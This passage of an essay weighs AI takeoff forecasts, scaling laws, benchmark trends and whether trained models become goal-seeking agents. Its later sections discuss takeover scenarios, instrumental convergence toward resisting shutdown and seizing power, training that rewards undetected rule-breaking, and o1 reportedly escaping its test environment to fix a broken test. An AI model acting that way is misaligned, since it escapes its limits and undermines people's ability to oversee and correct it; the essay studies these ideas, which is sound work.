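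Both men also thought gold less likely than many onlookers did. A commenter who put gold at 30 per cent outscored Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. Soon after the post appeared, a bettor lowered the market's probability from 58 per cent to 40 per cent, still far above either forecast. Yudkowsky won because he was less wrong than Christiano, which doesn't show that his theory of AI gave him a good forecast.

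Christiano had given a lower probability, 4 per cent, to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those contests. The models that won gold in 2025 did not solve the sixth problem, which was the hardest by his rule. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this question, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio between their forecasts from the result.

### Fifteen years after the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

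The 2008 debate is harder to score because Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom gave probabilities. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through the collected posts, a 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's later paper, looking for predictions that events had since tested. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

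| Question | What Hanson expected | What Yudkowsky expected | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge | A large database of facts is a promising start. | It will understand almost nothing. | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Brain emulation | It is slightly more likely to come first than hand-coded AI. | AI will come first. | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Sharing between systems | Designs will converge, so skills and improvements will spread. | Designs will differ, so most gains will stay local. | Hanson, clearly |
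| Computing power | Old methods will succeed on better hardware. | Insight will matter much more. | Hanson, clearly |
| Human knowledge | AI will need what people have accumulated. | A good design can do without most of it. | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Breadth from simple designs | Progress will take many small insights. | A few deep insights will be enough. | It depends on the reading |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, though other ways of weighing the questions could make them about equal or put Hanson well ahead.

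The database was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat turned to after EURISKO. Its staff enter facts by hand, such as by linking "Bob" to "engineer" with the relation "works as", and a program draws conclusions from them. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in such a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond simple logic. Its makers now claim it has 25 million rules and facts, and it still has customers, but leading language models don't use it. One commenter thought Hanson's error went deeper than 1a3orn allowed, because if Hanson admired Cyc for building up many skills by hand, he should have expected deep learning to fail.

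Yudkowsky came out only slightly ahead on brain emulation, because both men were very unsure of the dates. AI has moved much further ahead of brain emulation since the review, which slightly strengthens the verdict.

#### Sharing and computing power

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same design would struggle to exchange what they had learned. If each formed its own concept of an apple on first seeing one, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. 1a3orn answered that engineers now routinely reuse parts of trained networks. They can connect a language model to a network that processes images, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters.

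Several commenters rejected this verdict. Averaging two networks generally works only if both began as copies of the same partly trained network. Companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky would have predicted this. Others pointed out that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on GPT-4's answers. This favours Hanson, but such training copies GPT-4's behaviour rather than the internal concepts Yudkowsky had in mind.

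Improvements to the designs themselves have spread more easily. A better transformer can help with speech, text and images in any laboratory that learns about it. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had been talking about an AI that rewrites its own code, whose changes might be useless to other systems. The objection is fair. 1a3orn's evidence shows that human researchers' improvements spread, but Yudkowsky's claim was partly about self-rewriting AI, which did not exist in 2023.

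The most important verdict concerned computing power. 1a3orn dated the deep learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its builders used graphics processors, which let them train a much larger network than usual in about a week. Anyone who shared Yudkowsky's belief that a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind would have been very surprised by how much companies spent on hardware over the next decade.

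One commenter imagined sending modern chips back to 2008 or, alternatively, sending only the paper that introduced the transformer. The commenter thought researchers with the paper would get a long way on the hardware of the time, and would then have a reason to buy more. Others noted that a laptop can run a language model even though training one takes a data centre. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much less capable than GPT-4 and couldn't go on learning as a person does.

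Epoch AI's estimates are evidence against another commenter's claim that better methods were contributing more than extra computing power. They put the gain from better methods at a factor of about 2.8 a year, well below the growth in training compute. Better methods still matter, and bigger budgets help produce them by paying for experiments. But nothing since 2023 has made the desktop estimate credible again. Byrnes's gaming-card estimate is a modern version of it, and no one can test it until someone finds the method he expects.

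#### Human data and breadth

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and surpassed every human player within days. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence against Hanson's view, since the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson considered it weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could progress quickly without such knowledge.

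1a3orn countered with GPT-4, which is far more general than a Go program and was trained on a large part of everything people have written. 1a3orn also pointed out that DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game than Go, needed human games to get started. 1a3orn wrongly said the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which OpenAI trained through self-play. Whether these systems support the early picture depends on which kind will lead to general AI, and 1a3orn was unsure about that.

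Since then, the two approaches have partly merged. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets a pretrained model find solutions nobody showed it. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, so it shifts the evidence slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. But the training still starts from a model full of human knowledge, as Hanson would have expected.

The dispute over GPT-3's breadth is about what Yudkowsky had predicted. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that the brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, so one general mechanism must be able to learn car design. He added that GPT-3 had turned out to be even simpler and broader than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the collected Hanson-Yudkowsky debate for words such as "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

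Yudkowsky said that an AI with human-level skill at biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs. He also thought that roughly ten insights separated the AI of the time from human ability. But neither claim implies that the AI would have a simple design. Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small improvements, which is much how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

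One commenter disagreed with Altman's account and thought the two models differed mainly in computing power. The commenter bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code and at most two new insights. DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled GPT-4 at the end of 2024, is a partial test of that bet. It is still a transformer, but its developers changed how it handles attention, how it divides work among its experts and how precisely it stores numbers. Yudkowsky can cite its simple core design in support of his view, and Hanson can cite the many refinements in support of his.

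### How the scoring goes wrong

Counting verdicts can exaggerate the evidence, because several verdicts may share a cause. The spread of the transformer explains why designs converged, why improvements moved easily between laboratories and why networks became easier to combine. If these were three independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in Hanson's favour, together they would give 8 to 1, but they give only 2 to 1 if all three follow from one event. The questions also differ in relevance. The ease of sharing bears directly on whether one project can keep its gains, while Cyc's failure is almost no evidence about whether a few AI systems will suddenly surpass everyone else.

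Vague predictions are harder to judge. 1a3orn found searching through some 700 pages painful, and concluded that people who boast of a good record should point to specific forecasts. A later reviewer compared some of the writing to astrology, because readers couldn't agree on who had been right even after the events.

Precise forecasts are possible. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's numerical predictions with the results. When the best score on FrontierMath was 2 per cent, the median forecast for the year was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too cautious about Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62 per cent and the result was 82 per cent. Such questions are easy to score, but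 the answers are little help in judging theories of takeoff, because gradualists and defenders of the early picture could have made the same forecasts.

Questions closer to the dispute often can't be settled in time. Yudkowsky thought that a four-year doubling of world output before the world ended was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he noted in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end, when the winnings would be little use. Yudkowsky had also suggested that Christiano expected companies to spend $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano said he didn't expect that either, at least until people had already faced the danger of misaligned AI.

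People can also choose their evidence after seeing how things turned out. The most impressive new system in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, supported Yudkowsky's view on human knowledge, while the most impressive by 2023, GPT-4, supported Hanson's. To reduce this problem, 1a3orn kept to one collection of texts and left out a section of suggestive remarks that were not quite predictions, but still decided what counted as a prediction after the events. Christiano's list of what he would learn from a gold medal is less open to this problem, because he published it three years before any AI system won one.

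Another question is whether deep learning can confirm arguments that predate it. A commenter on LessWrong saw a tension between the claim that writers foresaw the danger of AI long ago by abstract reasoning and the claim that the case for it rests on a technical understanding of today's networks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns about anything built with methods like today's, and the commenter took this as a sign that deep learning was now the main source of worry. Others replied that Yudkowsky had made the argument long before deep learning worked, and that its success had mainly changed how soon he expected advanced AI.

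Both can be true, because the probability of a catastrophe from AI that arrives soon is a product:

probability of catastrophe soon = probability of advanced AI soon × probability of catastrophe if it comes soon

Suppose someone always put the last term at 90 per cent but gave advanced AI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving soon, for a product of 4.5 per cent. If better models raise that 5 per cent to 50, the product rises to 45 per cent. The person has good reason to be ten times as worried, although nothing has confirmed the old argument about what advanced AI would do. An event confirms that argument only if it is more probable when the argument is right than when it is wrong. Higher scores on ability tests rarely meet this condition, because Hanson, Christiano and Drexler also expected AI to keep improving.

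## Whether capability grows smoothly or in jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to keep improving, but disagreed about whether this would stay gradual. Part of the disagreement depends on what one measures, because a model's prediction error can fall steadily while its success at a particular task jumps from near zero to near perfect. The effect on the world may follow years later, or quickly once the technology is cheap and reliable enough to use.

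### Smooth error and abrupt success

The scaling law for prediction error is a power law:

error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, and *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The other term, *A* × *C*^(−α), is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, using a simpler formula without *E*.

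With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21 per cent. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). The curve has no jumps, and the gains look poor for the money. Developers pay for them because a small fall in error can make a large difference to which tasks a model can finish.

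Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
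| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | practically none |
| 99% | 95% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 60.6% |

Someone who tested only 50-step tasks would think the model had suddenly learned to do them. Testing only 5-step tasks would show gradual improvement, and testing only 500-step tasks would show none until the very end. Real tasks are often more forgiving, since a model may notice a mistake and fix it. The relevant reliability is then the chance of completing a step without leaving a mistake unfixed.

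The same arithmetic explains why the length of task a model can handle may grow so fast. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

This example supports Christiano's view, because it shows that a test score can jump even when the model improves gradually. But a customer who needs the 50-step task done gets almost nothing from the 90 per cent model, so the example also fits Yudkowsky's complaint that having most of a technology can bring almost none of its impact.

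### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one example, three-digit addition, the small versions of GPT-3 got almost every sum wrong, and accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

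Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from how the tests were scored. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden gain in the ability to add. When the researchers gave partial credit, the curves became much smoother. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent cases occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict scoring rule.

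Their reply did not explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining error fell below a certain value, after which performance began to rise. This pattern appeared even under scoring that gave partial credit.

Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), suggested that chance differences between training runs can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. At each size, they trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, networks of the same size tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, with few in between. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but training only one network at each size could show a jump. Developers usually train only one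 very large model at a time, so chance may account for some of the jumps they see.

By 2026 the argument had widened from particular skills to the scales used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that calling a new model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. No such scale exists for AI. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. Lewis also pointed out that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative, so raising the success rate from zero to a few per cent would matter more than all later gains.

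Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust straight trend lines. Stretching one part of a scale can turn steady growth into acceleration, or acceleration into a slowdown. But it can't hide a true break, because a gap between two successive models remains a gap on any scale that keeps them in order. The available series are therefore better evidence of whether progress has broken from its earlier trend than of its absolute speed.

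### A steady index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. A statistical method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, so that the gap between them predicts the model's score on that test. Models can then share a scale even if they were never run on the same tests. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

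iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. It adds that the best score on OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Neither figure is evidence of a sudden jump.

New test results also change the scores of old models. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it at 169, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5, so the change raised the implied growth between the two models from 15 points a year to 18. Ability also varies by field. Lee scored Astra at 170 in mathematics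 but 164 in software engineering, where an Anthropic model scored 167.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It tested models without outside tools, a setting that recent training has emphasised less.

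The pace may have changed again since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this to AI's help with the research. The estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepted that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Claude Mythos in spring 2026, with the rate otherwise unchanged.

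A doubled rate of progress is a bend in the curve, not a jump. The doubling may also be partly an illusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

High scores have not made the models reliable at real work either. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each task. Mantell and Stewart reported that none could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a later round, even the two newer models at the top of the index fell short of the standard for an employee.

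### Time horizons and their upper limit

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which the model's chance of success on this curve is one half. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work independently.

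METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for time horizons over the whole record at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, the older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher thought forecasts based on that trend looked much too conservative.

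METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks because too few of the tasks are that long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, the researchers need tasks that the model often fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If a suite had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could shift the estimated horizon by many hours.

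Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two skilled workers on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that this alone could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with uncertainty about how long each task takes. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This is because multiplying every horizon by the same amount shifts the line on a logarithmic graph up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make those tasks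 look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models' underlying ability rose at a constant rate, their time horizons would grow faster through this range and more slowly afterwards, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from the tasks rather than from faster gains in ability.

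On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

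Records of real work also suggest that the benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, about a year after Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

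In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Naam concluded that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from the chart predicted.

He is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures don't show slow growth at lower success rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. The true improvement may be larger or smaller, because staff could have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

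### A leap on unfamiliar puzzles

The clearest jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by acting. Scores depend on how many levels the player solves and how efficiently it solves them. People can solve them all, but the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model ran in the Standard harness, a program that feeds it information and carries out its actions, which lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms.

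At its usual rate, Epoch AI's index would have risen by only about seven or eight points in those six months. Part of the difference arises because a player has to finish one level of a game to reach the next. A model that cannot get past the first level therefore scores almost nothing, however close it came to finishing it.

Another part comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game, without retraining, when it could keep its past reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Astra likewise scored 99.9 per cent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's system. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize said that even this didn't prove general intelligence,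 because closed and predictable puzzles leave out much of the real world.

These results give Yudkowsky's view some support. A model's abilities can stay hidden until someone makes a small change to the software around it, and a forecast based on measured scores would miss them. But the hidden ability here was skill at puzzle games, and rival companies can add memory to their own models.

Mantell and Stewart describe a similar result from Epoch AI's test on Slay the Spire, a long strategy video game. Until about six months earlier, the best models struggled to finish the game at all. Several now win over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty, and Astra wins 98 per cent. At the highest difficulty, Astra wins 17 per cent, against an estimated 85 per cent for the best human players. How far Astra appears to have come therefore depends heavily on which difficulty is tested.

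### Whether reinforcement learning can keep up the pace

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that progress from extra computing power was about to slow. Developers had turned to reinforcement learning as gains from larger pretraining runs became harder to get, and Ord thought reinforcement learning used computing power very inefficiently.

He compared two curves that OpenAI had published for o1. The first showed that about a hundred times as much thinking before answering raised the model's score on a mathematics test from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The second, for reinforcement learning, was only half as steep, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much training. He found a similar pattern in o3's results.

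Ord then made a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one such step would take about a thousand times as much thinking per answer, or about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning had still been cheap to scale up because it started from a small base. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by only about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close behind. After that, he expected most gains from compute to come from letting models think for longer, which users have to pay for each time they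 use a model.

A year later, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in Epoch AI's index. Ord's curves could still be right, because they describe the return on compute with 2025 methods, and better methods can make up for a poor return. METR was confident that the speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. The essay on tenfold growth in METR's horizons also predicted a slower pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending, but said this could happen as late as 2027.

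If Ord is right about longer thinking, new abilities will tend to be expensive at first. ARC Prize, for example, paid $26,000 to run Astra on its puzzles. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in a test but spread slowly through the economy as it gets cheaper.

### From computing power to years

Scaling laws measure progress in compute, but people need to know how much time they have. Barnett's range, from automating a few tasks to automating almost everything, was five to ten factors of ten. An efficiency gain also counts as extra compute, because a method that needs half the operations has the same effect as doubling them. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the product, known as effective compute, grows 15-fold. That is slightly above the estimates by Epoch AI's researchers. The time is then:

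years = factors of ten to cross / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Growth of 15 times a year is about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so covering Barnett's range would take between 4 and 8.5 years. If the range began with GPT-4 in March 2023 and growth continued at that rate, it would end between mid-2027 and late 2031.

Tom Davidson defined the distance more carefully in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means automation would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

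Davidson's best guess was that a system able to do 100 per cent of tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20 per cent, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The evidence for this was thin. Scott Alexander explained some of it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The difference in brain size between more and less able people corresponds to less than a tenfold difference in compute, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-4 took 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that step seemed smaller than the one from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks, so the gap may be larger.

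In a simple version of his model, human investment alone raises effective compute about 3.2-fold a year on average. The table compares that rate with 15-fold growth.

| Distance to cross | Whose estimate | Years at 15-fold growth | Years at 3.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 factor of ten | Davidson, low | 0.9 | 2 |
| 4 factors | Davidson, best guess | 3.4 | 8 |
| 5 factors | Barnett, low | 4.3 | 10 |
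| 8 factors | Davidson, high | 6.8 | 16 |
| 10 factors | Barnett, high | 8.5 | 20 |

Davidson assumed slower growth because a company can't keep raising its share of the world's AI chips forever. Once the largest training run uses most of them, growth has to come from making more chips and using them better. The same limit will eventually apply to the 15-fold rate.

Davidson's full model also let AI speed up research and chip-making, and he ran it many times with different assumptions. This period lasted about three years in the median run, less than 0.8 years in one run in ten, and more than 12.5 years in another one in ten. His own forecast had the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the period ended.

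Almost anyone would call three years fast, but the model contains no jumps. Davidson assumed that ability rises continuously with research and that AI comes from improving current methods, so his results are not evidence against people like Byrnes, who expect a new method. He widened his forecast partly to allow for discontinuities that the model left out. It is also hard to tell whether the three years have begun because, as Davidson acknowledged, the share of tasks AI can perform is difficult to measure. The trials at Epoch AI show that a system can score well on tests without working reliably.

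### Christiano's test of world output

Christiano proposed judging the takeoff by its effect on the economy. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

Neither doubling has happened, so the test remains open. But the sooner transformative AI arrives, the less likely Christiano's forecast is to come true. If annual growth rose to 19 per cent at the start of 2027, the four-year doubling would take until the end of 2030, and a one-year doubling that began before then would count as a fast takeoff.

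Davidson estimated that AI able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, whereas a doubling would have to add $100 trillion. If full automation followed three years later and superintelligence within another year, a four-year doubling would barely fit between the 20 per cent mark and superintelligence. Delays in putting AI to use might leave more time, but only if they held back the one-year doubling more than the four-year one. Technology could therefore improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test.

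Davidson considered using economic growth as his own measure and rejected it. Growth is easy to observe, but he pointed out that AI's abilities might increase explosively while bottlenecks limited or delayed the effect on output. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms before new technology shows up in world output. Winning a war or gaining control of a government might take less time, so people could lose control of events before growth picked up.

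Critics of the test point out that by 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and controlled many of the world's sea routes, but world output did not accelerate strongly until the nineteenth century. Someone watching only world output would have missed a decisive change in who held power. National figures showed earlier signs of it. Britain's population took about 500 years to grow from 2 million to 3.9 million, then more than doubled between 1500 and 1700. Output in the leading countries, or the value of AI companies, might likewise reveal a change sooner than world output.

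The test can also miss an AI that gains power before it transforms the economy. Suppose a government trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is too expensive to replace most workers, so economic output might take four years to double, and the takeoff would count as slow. But a single copy advising a ruler could be worth the price from the first day, and it might gain lasting influence over the government long before output doubled.

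## Whether large trained models become agents

An AI adviser might gain lasting influence over a government without aiming for it, but the early picture is of an agent that has its own objectives and seeks such influence. This kind of agency has at least four parts, and a system can have some without the others.

| Part of agency | How to check for it | Why the early picture needs it |
|---|---|---|
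| Planning over many steps | Set a job in which each step depends on earlier ones. | Taking control of anything important is a long project. |
| Persistence against obstacles | Undo the system's work or block its usual route. | People and safeguards will be in the way. |
| The same goals across situations | Offer the same choice in different words and settings. | Thousands of copies have to work towards one end. |
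| Goals that outlast the task | End the task and watch what the system does next. | The system needs a reason to gather power that no task requires. |

A system that only plans and persists will work hard at whatever job it is given. It can do great damage if the job is badly chosen, but copies with different jobs will pursue different goals, and none will have a reason to continue once its job is done. People can supply some of what these systems lack. For example, a company can give every copy of a model the same open-ended goal by telling it to keep raising the company's profits.

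Models' time horizons have grown quickly, so few people now doubt that models can plan over many steps. The other three parts are more disputed.

### Why agency might come with ability

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would develop the same few drives. Unless its designers took special care, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off, and would try to acquire more resources. The idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful is now called instrumental convergence.

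A simple case shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and nine others by continuing to run. If its objective gives the ten outcomes random values, the best one is among the nine 90 per cent of the time, so the agent usually does better by running. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems about power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) explains that this reasoning is about the average over all theoretically possible objectives. But developers don't choose objectives at random. For example, someone who trains a system to stop on request is trying to make shutting down the best outcome.

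Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the theorems and a leading informal argument. He concluded that neither establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. For example, a delivery robot has a reason to keep its battery charged, but that doesn't by itself give it a reason to seize the power station.

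*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls an important kernel of truth in Omohundro's idea. It argues that the idea is more likely to predict agents' behavior when they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because a little extra power may not be worth what an agent gives up to get it, while near-absolute power would help with almost any goal. If so, instrumental convergence matters most in the world the early picture describes, where one system can get far ahead of everyone else.

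A tool AI only calculates, and people approve and carry out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argued that such systems would be less efficient and less economically valuable than agents, because waiting for a person is slow. Gwern also argued that they would be less intelligent, because agents can choose what to learn from and what to work out next.

Companies have since put their models into programs that take actions, much as Gwern expected. The claim about intelligence has been less accurate, since models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they take no actions. Demand also explains only part of agency. Customers will pay for a system that plans and keeps trying, but they have little reason to pay for one that has its own plans after the job is done.

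*Tools want to become agents* adds that even a tool AI might recommend being made an agent. Someone might ask it for the best plan using the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A person would still have to accept the plan.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks puts more direct pressure on a model to persist. If a task has five obstacles, a model that gives up at each one 20 per cent of the time will get past all five in about 33 per cent of attempts (0.8⁵), compared with 77 per cent for a model that gives up 5 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only finished tasks will therefore favour persistence, whether or not its developers intend it. It will also favour breaking rules to finish a task if the scorer doesn't detect it.

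In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence of persistence, but o1 was still working on the test it had been given.

### Why it might not

In the essay "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus gave the best-known argument against treating language models as agents. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it can write both sides of a quarrel. Janus concluded that any goals belong to the characters it writes, and that the model is more like the laws of physics, which give rise to people with goals but have none themselves.

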